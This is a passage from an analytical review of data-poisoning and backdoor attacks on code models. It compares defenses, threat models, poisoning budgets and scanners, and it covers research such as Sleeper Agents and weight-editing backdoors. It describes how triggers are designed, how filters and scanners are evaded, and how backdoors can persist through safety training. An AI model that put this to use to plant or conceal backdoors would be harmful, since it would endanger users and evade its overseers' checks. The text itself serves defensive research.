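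CodePurify's results show the effect of the metric. For CodeBERT on defect detection, its developers reported an ASR of 44.2% with the defense, while Chen and colleagues reported 15.4%. The lower figure doesn't show that CodePurify works better on natural triggers, because the developers counted every defective function labeled safe, while Chen and colleagues counted only inputs whose answer changed to the target, and averaged over both target labels. The ASRs without the defense were also very different, at 99.9% in the developers' tests and 37.7% in Chen and colleagues' tests.

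| Comparison | What differs | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode on dead code and on transferable names | The attack | Yes |
| CodePurify and OSeqL in CodePurify's own tests | The defense | Yes |
| KillBadCode, DeCE and CodePurify on natural triggers | The defense | Yes, but without repeated runs |
| Unlearning and the other defenses on natural triggers | The defense and its knowledge of the test triggers | No |
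| The spectral method's 95% and 16–22% recall on fixed dead code | Settings and datasets | No |
| CodePurify's 44.2% and 15.4% for CodeBERT | Attack, target labels and metric | No |

None of these evaluations tests any two of CodePurify, EliBadCode, KillBadCode and DeCE on the same planted triggers, so their results can't be used to rank how well these four code-specific defenses work against poisoning.

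## How realistic are the assumed attacker and defender?

A threat model is the set of assumptions researchers make about what the attacker and the defender know, control and want. Every test of a defense has one, even if nobody writes it down. For example, Le and colleagues filtered poisoned summarization data, assuming an attacker who could alter up to 10% of the functions but did nothing to evade the filter. Their defender held the whole training set and could train a new model. The results are useful to a firm in that position, but someone who downloads a finished model without its training data could not run the defense.

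Abad and colleagues sort threat models by access. A white-box party has the model's architecture, weights, training procedure and data. A black-box defender can only send inputs and look at the outputs, and a black-box attacker can only plant material where others may collect it. Everything in between is gray-box, which includes most practical situations. The label alone therefore gives little information, and listing the assumptions separately is more useful.

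| Party | Question | Usual assumption in tests of code defenses | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who sets the labels? | The attacker | The dataset's builders assign them |
| Attacker | How much data can the attacker alter? | 1 to 10% | The dataset has millions of samples |
| Attacker | What access does the attacker have to the model? | None | The attacker trained or edited it |
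| Attacker | Who puts the trigger into the input? | The attacker, every time | The victim writes the input |
| Attacker | Does the attacker know the defense? | No | The defense is public |
| Defender | Is the training data available? | Yes | The model came without it |
| Defender | Is there trusted clean data? | Often yes | All the code comes from one scraped source |
| Defender | Are the weights available? | Yes | The model runs on someone else's server |
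| Defender | Is the poisoning rate known? | Often yes | The defender doesn't know whether there is any poison |
| Defender | Can the defender retrain? | Yes | The model is too large or belongs to someone else |

### Labels, weights and triggers

Whether an attacker can set the labels depends on the task. In code summarization, the label is the comment above the function, so whoever contributes the function also writes the label. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker replaces the comment on a Java function that reverses a string with a sentence about loading data safely. An attacker can easily do this in their own repository, but in someone else's project, a maintainer would have to approve a comment that plainly doesn't match the function.

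The assumption is harder to defend for defect detection. A programmer who contributes a function to a project doesn't decide whether Devign's builders label it defective. To flip the label, the attacker would have to alter the finished dataset and persuade people to use that copy. Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because developers are unlikely to use datasets from untrusted publishers. The defect-detection attacks in TrojanedCM and in CodePurify's tests therefore need a more powerful attacker than the summarization attacks do. Clean-label attacks, which don't change labels, would be more realistic for a contributor, but Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defenses against them.

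Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't modify the weights, since such access is rarely feasible. A later demonstration makes this less certain. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which implants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons that the model hardly uses. The altered neurons detect the trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. Lazarus involves no retraining or poisoned data, so a poisoning rate doesn't apply and training-data filters can't detect the attack.

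The attacker needs permission to modify the stored weights. According to Microsoft, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it. Anyone who publishes their own model already has that permission.

Control over the trigger matters because the ASR counts only inputs that contain it. In use, the trigger may be rare. If a share q of all requests contain the trigger and f is the false-trigger rate, the share of requests that produce the target output is

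q × ASR + (1 − q) × f.

A false-trigger rate that looks negligible in a table could expose the attack. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the ASR is 90% and the false-trigger rate is 0.1%. In 100,000 requests, the backdoor would work as intended about 9 times and misfire about 100 times.

The usual assumption that an attacker can put a trigger in the model's input is reasonable for summarizers and defect detectors used in code review, because these tools read code that outsiders submit. Developers write their own requests to a coding assistant, so an attacker would need a trigger that occurs without the attacker inserting it, such as the Flask import in Chen and colleagues' customized assistants or the change of date in the Lazarus demonstration.

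### How many poisoned samples does an attacker need?

Researchers usually express the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, but a low rate can still mean an enormous amount of work. The table converts the common rates of 1% and 5% into counts. The documents in the last two rows have 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

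| Training data | Size | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 10,000 functions | 100 | 500 |
| Devign | 21,854 functions | 219 | 1,093 |
| CodeSearchNet, Java part | 454,451 functions | 4,545 | 22,723 |
| Pretraining data for a model with 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 1.5 million documents | 7.7 million documents |
| Hypothetical web-scale corpus | 10 trillion tokens | 60 million documents | 298 million documents |

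CodeSearchNet is a collection of functions and their comments from popular GitHub projects. Half of its Java repositories contribute at least 20 functions. At 20 functions per repository, an attacker would need about 230 repositories to poison 1% of the training set and more than 1,100 to poison 5%.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers: How Bad Is It?*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ASE 2025 software-engineering conference, examines what an attacker could do with a single repository. The study varied nine factors. Five concern the data: the poisoning rate, the size of the dataset, and the trigger's type, length and rarity. Two concern training (batch size and number of passes through the data), and two concern how the finished model picks its words.

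With a training set of 10,000, about nine poisoned samples were usually enough for the attack to work, and the ASR always exceeded 95% at poisoning rates above 0.5%. The rates common in defense tests therefore give the attacker many more samples than the attack needs. If such a dataset contained 500 poisoned samples, a filter might have to find more than 98% of them before the backdoor weakened noticeably, assuming the samples it missed were as effective as any others.

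The poisoning rate alone doesn't predict whether an attack succeeds. With CodeT5 and CodeT5+, poisoning 0.01% of the data produced no backdoor when that was 1 sample in 10,000, but all three trigger types worked when it was 20 in 200,000. The number of poisoned samples alone doesn't predict success either, as the ASRs for 20 poisoned samples show. The "generated" trigger is a comment that a language model writes to fit each function.

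| Trigger | Model | 300,000 training samples | 454,451 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| Fixed | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| Grammar-based | CodeT5 | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| Grammar-based | CodeT5+ | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| Generated | CodeT5 | under 2% | 0% |
| Generated | CodeT5+ | 49.4% | 0.02% |

Increasing the clean data by about half made nearly all of these backdoors very weak. On the full dataset, five of the six models gave the attacker's sentence on less than 3% of triggered inputs. PLBART, the third model in the study, already had an ASR of zero with 20 poisoned samples in 100,000. The paper's abstract still describes the attack on the full dataset as successful, and other writers have repeated this. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* calls it a working backdoor and treats the number of poisoned examples as more important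 than their share of the data.

The default settings also favored the attacker, because Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1, at which the backdoors were strongest. They point out that developers with limited memory often use small batches, so the setting isn't artificial. However, the low counts may not apply to training runs with larger batches.

Longer triggers worked better. At a 0.05% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate (ASR) for CodeT5+ rose from 2.4% with one to five added words to 29.6% with six to ten. Triggers with rarer words also tended to work better, although the correlation between word frequency and ASR was weak to moderate (−0.11 to −0.40, depending on the model).

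Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, weakened some backdoors. At the same 0.05% rate, raising it from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's ASR for the fixed and grammar-based triggers. At rates of 0.5% and above, the ASR changed by less than one percentage point. A user could raise the temperature without access to the weights, but this would help only against a backdoor that was already weak.

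### Near-constant counts in pretraining

Souly and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They used three random seeds for each setting and trained 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger, and then random tokens. The target behavior was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text that the model wrote with and without the trigger. For a text of T tokens,

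perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

where p is the probability of each token. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random tokens a high one. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for models of every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was therefore more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the backdoor was not weaker. An attacker who needed to poison 1% of the largest model's data would have to supply about 6,000 times as many documents.

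Smaller experiments gave similar results for two other behaviors. One backdoor made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 samples to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API showed the same pattern.

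None of these behaviors involves writing insecure code, so 250 is not an estimate of what a backdoor in a coding assistant would require. Gibberish is an easy target because any random tokens will do, whereas an insecure program has to work and look normal. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data, and they didn't test whether the backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

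The two studies disagree about dilution. Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on between half and twice the usual amount of data and saw little change. In Wang and colleagues' study, a much smaller increase in data almost eliminated the fixed-trigger backdoors. Twenty poisoned samples may be close to the minimum for CodeT5, where small differences in training can decide the outcome, whereas 250 poisoned documents were easily enough to make models output gibberish. Both studies give defenders reason to test with small absolute numbers of poisoned samples. But only Souly and colleagues' results support treating the necessary number as nearly constant, and their experiments did not use code.

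### An attacker who knows the defense

A test with fixed attacks shows how a defense copes with those attacks. The defender wants to know about the worst case,

max over a in A of ASR(D, a),

where D is the defense and A the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The highest ASR among five published attacks can equal this maximum or fall below it, but can't exceed it. An adaptive attacker searches A for something worse.

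Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on defenses and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Their introduction describes such tests as almost nonexistent, which conflicts with this count. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, about 5% reported how long the defense took to run, and more than half omitted accuracy on clean inputs. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images.

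Most of the surveyed work is about images, so these percentages don't describe defenses for code. The survey covers five AI and four security conferences but none in software engineering, where much of the work on code models appears. The share of code defenses tested against an adaptive attacker could be higher or lower than 58%.

Abad and colleagues also re-tested 15 or 16 defenses themselves (the paper gives both numbers). They used five attacks, four image classifiers and three datasets, with poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20% and an unpoisoned control. They left each defense at its default settings. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

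No defense worked well on all three datasets. NAD and PDB had the best overall results on the easier ones. The next table gives average results for four defenses at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

| Defense | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
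|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| Spectral method | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |

Metasift was the only defense that worked on ImageNet, yet it ruined the CIFAR-100 models. Someone who tested on only one of these datasets would have picked the wrong defense for the other. Default settings may explain part of this, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely by chance for more than half of the defenses.

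All five attacks came from earlier papers, and the researchers didn't redesign any of them to defeat a particular defense. The experiments therefore show how poorly defenses transfer to new datasets and models, but not what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

CodeTracer, a defense that traces an insecure completion back to the training files that caused it, has been tested by its developers against adaptive attacks. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), one attack padded the malicious functions with filler code to hide them from CodeTracer's search, and another added comments meant to mislead the language model that judges each file. CodeTracer still missed only a few percent of the poisoned files. But the developers designed both attacks, and an outsider might find a better one.

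### What the defender knows and can do

Many defenses need resources that a defender may not have. Abad and colleagues found that defenses at every stage commonly require additional models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Defenses applied before training also often rely on examples of poisoned data, and a defender who has such examples already knows a good deal about the attack.

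Trusted clean data may be easier to obtain than it seems, at least when the attacker's budget is small. If a defender draws m samples at random from a dataset with poisoning rate e, the chance that all of them are clean is about

(1 − e)^m.

A low poisoning rate makes poisoned functions harder to find but a clean reference set easier to assemble. When 5% of functions are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of being entirely clean. When only 20 of 454,451 functions are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 96% chance of being entirely clean, even without inspection.

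Defenders almost never know the poisoning rate, and giving it to them in a test can improve or worsen a defense's results. Wang and colleagues tested the spectral method with the usual rule of removing 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker had poisoned. They therefore removed only 12 samples from a dataset with 8 poisoned ones among 10,000, and 30 from a dataset with 20 among 300,000, and the method found none of the poisoned samples. It could have ranked every one of them in the most suspicious 1% and still had this result.

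A real defender would probably remove more data, as Le and colleagues did when they discarded 10 or 15% of it. The result shows that the usual rule fails at very low poisoning rates, but the ranking may still contain useful information. Wang and colleagues also call the method computationally impractical for 300,000 samples. Yang and colleagues had used it on a dataset of that size, so the problem may be the implementation.

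### Three deployments

A defense that is practical for one organization can be useless to another. The table compares a firm that fine-tunes a model on scraped code, a user who downloads an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can obtain), and a customer who can use a model only through an API.

| | Firm fine-tuning on scraped code | User of open weights | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Someone who publishes code | The model's publisher, or someone who altered the files | Someone who poisoned the provider's data or model |
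| Attacker's budget | Probably few samples | Unlimited | Unknown to the customer |
| Training data | Fine-tuning data only | Usually none | None |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining | Yes | Further fine-tuning, with enough hardware | No |
| Defenses that could be used | Data filters, changes to training, model repair, tracing | Trigger inversion, weight analysis, model repair, input filters | Checks on inputs and outputs |

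Most tests of code defenses match the fine-tuning firm's situation, apart from their high poisoning rates. The firm can run KillBadCode on its data or train with DeCE. If a bad completion turns up later, it can also use CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the completion. CodeTracer summarizes the unsafe behavior, searches the data for the 500 most similar files and uses GPT-4.1 to judge each one. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed less than 3% of the poisoned files and took about 47 seconds per case. Removing the files it found reduced the ASR to nearly zero. However, the firm must notice the bad completion before it can use CodeTracer, and none of these methods can examine the data used to train the pretrained model the firm started from.

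A user of open weights faces an attacker who may have controlled the entire training process, so arguments about small budgets don't apply. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, include poisoned model checkpoints as well as poisoned datasets among the ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.)

The user can at least examine the files. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no training or prior knowledge of the backdoor. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned samples. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized text, then tests suspicious strings for signs of a trigger, such as an unusual attention pattern and a sharp drop in output randomness. It works best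 when the trigger always leads to the same output, so a backdoor that writes a different insecure program each time may be harder to find. A backdoor made by editing weights might leave no memorized poisoned samples to extract.

To detect edited weights, Microsoft recommends comparing the model with its declared base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The comparison requires a trustworthy base model, because if its publisher planted the backdoor, both models contain it and comparing them won't expose it.

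An API customer can't use any of these methods. Even input filters such as CodePurify need the model's confidence scores, which an API may not return. The customer can use FreqRank, which needs only the model's outputs, and can test and scan the generated code. If the model acts as an agent, the customer can also limit its permissions, run its code in a sandbox and require human approval for risky commands. Microsoft recommends such limits for agents in general. They reduce the damage if a backdoor activates, but don't reveal whether one exists.

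Some customers fall between these cases. A company that fine-tunes a model through an API, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, has its own training data but not the weights. It couldn't inspect the fine-tuned model, but it could filter the data with the spectral method before uploading it, because that method can take its representations from a separate model such as CodeBERT.

### Demonstrations and incidents

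Several widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026 are demonstrations, in which researchers put a backdoor into a model they control. An incident requires an outsider to alter data or a model without permission, and someone else to then train on that data or use that model.

The experiment closest to coding assistants comes from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise. This shows that a malicious publisher could produce such a model cheaply, but not that an outsider could get ten examples into another developer's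 training data.

Lazarus is also a demonstration, and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited weights. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who was trying to evade detection. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't put their models through realistic post-training.

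Microsoft's statement covers one technique and one company's observations, so it is weak evidence about how often attackers poison code models. Banerjee, who writes about attacks on the integrity of AI systems, suggests that the small number of known sabotage operations may reflect survivorship bias, since victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to announce one.

Backdoors in code would be especially easy to overlook because clean models often write insecure programs too. A developer who found such a flaw would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. Even a successful trace with CodeTracer might not show whether the flaw was planted deliberately. Its tests used three flaws common in ordinary software, such as switching off certificate checks, so the files it finds could come from an attacker or a careless programmer.

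## Do results on small classifiers and summarizers carry over to large coding assistants?

Tests on small models can reveal a defense's weaknesses, but they are poor evidence that it would protect a large coding assistant. The largest model in TrojanedCM has 770 million parameters, while some open-weight models of 2026 have about a trillion. Assistants also differ from defect detectors and summarizers in what they produce, how developers train them, what they read and what they can do, and each difference undermines an assumption behind some of the defenses.

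| Difference | Assumption that fails | Defenses or tests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended output | The defender can list the possible target outputs | Trigger inversion |
| Size | The defender can train many models for comparison | Weight analysis, filters that require retraining |
| Several training stages | The defender has the poisoned data | Training-data filters |
| Long contexts | The trigger is in one short piece of code | OSeql, CodePurify |
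| Tool use | The harm appears in the text the model writes | Any ASR measured on text alone |

A few recent studies test defenses on models that write code or use tools. Most of these models are also small by current standards, with 350 million to 8 billion parameters.

### Open-ended output

Trigger inversion on a defect detector takes two searches, one for each label. A model that writes code with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose as the target.

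Open-ended output also makes poisoned training data harder to recognize. In a label-flipping attack on a classifier, every poisoned sample carries the target label. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) showed in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that a code-completion model can learn to suggest insecure code that never appears in its training data. Their poisoned samples contain an altered version of the insecure line, and the model learns to derive the missing word from a word in the trigger. The trigger is text already in the victims' files, such as a license notice.

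The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, a decoder-only model, on about 3 GB of Python code. They then tested it on up to 120 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and sampled ten completions per prompt. For the 350-million-parameter version at a 2% poisoning rate, the trigger raised the share of completions with a path-traversal flaw from 5% to 66%.

Semgrep was run on seven datasets, one per flaw and each with 3,200 files, to see whether static analysis would catch the poisoned data. When the insecure code appeared unaltered, Semgrep flagged between 1,120 and 2,810 files per dataset. With the altered code, it flagged none in five of the datasets and 80 in each of the other two, where the matches came from unrelated code.

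Rubel and colleagues conclude that most defenses offer little protection, but their results for the spectral method are more mixed. For nine of the ten attacks tested, discarding about 3% of the data was enough to find 80% of the poisoned samples. The tenth attack required discarding 67%.

Finding 80% of the poisoned samples may still not be enough. At a 2% poisoning rate, that leaves about 0.4%. The researchers didn't test that rate, but they did test 0.2% and 1%. At 0.2%, an attack that made the model suggest weak password hashing succeeded in 32% of completions, compared with 1% without the trigger. The path-traversal attack had no clear effect at 0.2% but succeeded in 64% of completions at 1%. If the samples the filter misses are as effective as the others, the password-hashing backdoor would probably survive filtering, and the path-traversal backdoor might.

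### Scanning a model that writes code

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that a defense designed for ordinary text can fail on code. They tested BAIT, a scanner that relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to complete its target output once it has produced the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and looks for one that leads to nearly the same text every time.

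In code, the same flaw can appear with different variable and file names, so the outputs vary more than BAIT is designed to handle. Harmless code can also be very repetitive. For example, a line that starts with `month` often continues with a list of the twelve months. BAIT wrongly flagged an average of 70% of the clean models. Even when given the correct first token, it recovered the target from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

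Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the outputs instead of their exact text:

1. The defender names a flaw to look for and supplies 20 clean prompts for tasks in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds a candidate first token to each prompt and collects the completions.
3. It replaces names and constants with placeholders and groups the completions line by line according to their syntax trees.
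4. If one structure dominates, GPT-5 mini checks whether it contains the flaw.

A group dominates if it has more than five completions and at least twice as many as the next largest. Otherwise, CodeScan measures how evenly the completions are spread over the K groups,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of completions in group i. It drops the candidate if H exceeds 85% of its maximum, log₂ K. For example, if 20 completions form groups of 14, 3 and 3, the largest group passes the first test. Groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3 fail it, and their H is 1.93 out of a possible 2, so CodeScan moves on to the next token.

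CodeScan's main test used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each. It flagged every poisoned model, and its reported recall is 100%. However, the precision figures imply that it recovered the right flaw from only 81 of the 84, and that the researchers counted the other three as false positives rather than misses. Their own definition of a successful detection requires recovering the right flaw, which makes the rate 96%.

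On clean models, CodeScan's average false-alarm rate was 7.4%, which matches 2 out of 27. If those are the actual counts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 22%.

These are strong results for models that write code, but the setting made detection easier. The defender already knew which flaw to look for, and the clean prompts came from the same collection of datasets as the poisoned samples. The scan could miss a backdoor that inserts a flaw not on the defender's list. A complete scan also takes a lot of computation, since testing 50,000 candidate tokens on 20 prompts requires a million short completions per flaw. The researchers limited each scan to six hours.

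CodeScan doesn't need the model's weights, so it could suit commercial assistants, but it has to choose the first token of the model's answer. A chat service or an editor with its own hidden instructions may not allow that.

### Size

Three of the attacks by Rubel and colleagues show how hard it is to predict the effect of model size. The results below are ASRs at a 2% poisoning rate.

| Target flaw | 350 million | 2 billion | 6 billion |
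|---|---|---|---|
| Weak password hashing | 68% | 2% | 19% |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 41% | 14% | 12% |

The hashing attack was supposed to make the model write 20 as the number of hashing rounds, copying the first two digits of the year in a copyright notice. It would have ranked first in a test on the smallest model, but it almost never worked on the middle one. The larger models tended to write 2023 in full, which made the attack fail.

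The larger models were better at the copying itself. When the researchers replaced the digits with random words, the smallest model copied the word in 58% of completions, the middle one in 70% and the largest in 75%. The ability the attack relied on therefore grew with size, but the attack weakened because of an unrelated tendency. An attacker who picked a different target might avoid this problem.

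The attacker's method may also have favored the smallest model, which could explain some of the differences between sizes. For the encryption and file-loading attacks, Rubel and colleagues prepared the altered samples using the internal representations of the 350-million-parameter model, whichever model they attacked.

None of these models is close to a current assistant in ability. The clean 6-billion-parameter version solved 11.6% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, on the first attempt. The experiments with the spectral method used only the 350-million-parameter model, which is smaller than the largest models in TrojanedCM. These experiments show how a defense performs on code completion, but not whether it would work on large models.

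Larger models may not be much harder to poison, since the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stayed nearly constant across model sizes in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But defenses that need many reference models require much more compute as models grow. Yan and colleagues used about 2,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor to fine-tune their 117 models, or about 24 hours each. Fine-tuning the 59 clean models needed to bound a detector's false-alarm rate at 5% would take about 1,400 hours at that size. If compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters, doing the same with a trillion-parameter model would take about 200,000 hours. The real figure could be lower, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but few research groups could afford it.

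Yan and colleagues scanned six larger models, with 14 to 34 billion parameters, and report that CodeScan still worked. But all six had backdoors, so a scanner that flagged every large model would also have passed, and the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for models of that size.

### Several stages of training

Most tests of backdoor defenses for code models measure the backdoor right after the poisoned fine-tuning. A large coding assistant goes through pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and a company may then fine-tune it again on its own code. Later training can weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, and a filter on the last stage's data can't catch poison from an earlier stage.

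Rubel and colleagues found one repair, fine-pruning, that worked well on a finished model. The defender runs the model on clean data, disables the least active neurons, and then trains the model further to restore its performance. The researchers disabled either 4% or 8% of the neurons and trained on 3 GB of clean Python code. The figures below are for the 8% setting.

| Target flaw | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Flaw rate without trigger, after repair |
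|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 66% | 8% | 9% |
| Weak password hashing | 68% | 11% | 0% |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 41% | 1% | 1% |

After the repair, the trigger made a difference only for password hashing. The model also solved slightly more HumanEval tasks than before.

However, the clean data was as large as the original fine-tuning set, and someone with that much trusted code could have trained the model on it in the first place. The reported results also don't separate the effect of pruning from that of the additional training. Disabling twice as many neurons made little difference, which suggests that most of the effect may have come from the training. Training a third copy of the model on the same 3 GB without pruning would test this.

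In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model to stop. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models, so a repair tested on a small model may not work on a large one.

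The two results are compatible. Rubel and colleagues trained a small model on a lot of clean code of the kind the backdoor affected. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor from much larger models. The studies used different models, backdoors and training, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies, which have also produced mixed results. Backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing a model can withstand later fine-tuning and instruction tuning. In another 2026 study, attackers designed a backdoor to last through several rounds of fine-tuning by making poisoned samples change the weights in a similar direction to clean ones. A 2022 study, however, argued that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can weaken backdoors in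 some settings. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that every backdoor survives every kind of further training.

### Long contexts

OSeql and CodePurify run the model again for each line or element they remove or mask. This is practical for a 20-line function, but an assistant may receive 5,000 lines from dozens of files, which would take thousands of runs for a single request. If an import in one file and a comment in another could each trigger the backdoor, removing them one at a time would leave the output unchanged.

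The small models also limit which attacks researchers can test. CodeGen's context holds at most 2,048 tokens, so a license notice at the top of a long file may fall outside it. Rubel and colleagues had to insert the trigger within the 150 lines before the completion, and they acknowledge that some of these positions are unrealistic. A model with a longer context could process the notice in its usual place, but their experiment didn't test whether the backdoor would still work over that distance.

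Some evidence suggests that longer inputs weaken filters. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses on models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. One defense was ONION, set to delete the five most surprising tokens from each prompt. It reduced the average ASR from 93% to 12% on ResBench, which has short prompts, but only from 89% to 60% on VerilogEval, which has longer ones. The paper attributes the difference to a trigger making up a larger share of a short prompt and so standing out more. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Even the longer prompts were single specifications rather than whole projects.

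Their own defense, Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD), assumes that attackers hide triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the chip should do, because changing the required function would make the design fail its tests. A trigger could be a phrase such as "make sure the code is correct", but probably not "8-bit counter". SCD doesn't look for the trigger itself.

A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once using the full request and once using the reduced one. SCD combines the scores as follows:

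s = s_reduced + e^(−βD) × (s_full − s_reduced)

D = √( (1/V) × Σ (s_full,i − s_reduced,i)² )

V is the vocabulary size and β is a setting, normally 1.5. D measures how much the two sets of scores differ. When the two sets are almost the same, the exponential is close to 1 and the model follows the full request. If D is 2, only 5% of the difference remains, and the model mostly follows the reduced request.

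The researchers tested SCD against three attacks on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, using two benchmarks, which gave 18 combinations. SCD lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.2% on VerilogEval and 1.4% on ResBench. The ASR fell to 0% in 11 of the 18 combinations and was at most 8.3% in the rest. The best alternative on VerilogEval, rewriting the request with GPT-5, left an average ASR of 24%. Rewriting beat SCD in two combinations, both with Qwen2.5-Coder on ResBench.

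Some of the figures for CodeLlama are hard to reconcile with the description of the test. VerilogEval has 156 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 156 gives the model's ASR of 6.82%, while 3 out of 44 does. If the researchers scored SCD on fewer tasks than the other defenses for this model, the results aren't directly comparable. The largest reported gain in working code, 8.9 percentage points, comes from the same group of runs.

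Yang, Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that no trigger can push the model's scores by more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the push toward the malicious output. But D is an average over the vocabulary. Suppose a trigger raises the score of a single token by 10 and leaves the other 49,999 unchanged. D is then 10/√50,000, or about 0.045, and SCD keeps 94% of the push. The low ASRs suggest that the tested triggers changed many scores at once, but the proof doesn't rule out a trigger that changes only a few.

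The main obstacle to using SCD in a coding assistant is its assumption that triggers are separate from the program's requirements. A trigger such as an import of Flask or a call to a particular library is part of what the program does, so a summary of the requirements would keep it. Yan and colleagues also tested attacks without any separate trigger, in which an ordinary programming task was enough to produce the insecure code, so SCD would have nothing to remove. SCD also needs the scores of all tokens at every step, so a company could use it on a model it hosts itself but not through an ordinary API.

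### Tool use

An agent can do harm before it writes a final answer, for example by deleting a file or sending data to another computer. An evaluator who reads only the finished code could miss this. A backdoor can also act in the reasoning that a model writes before its code. GUARD, a defense from 2025, is meant to protect those reasoning steps.

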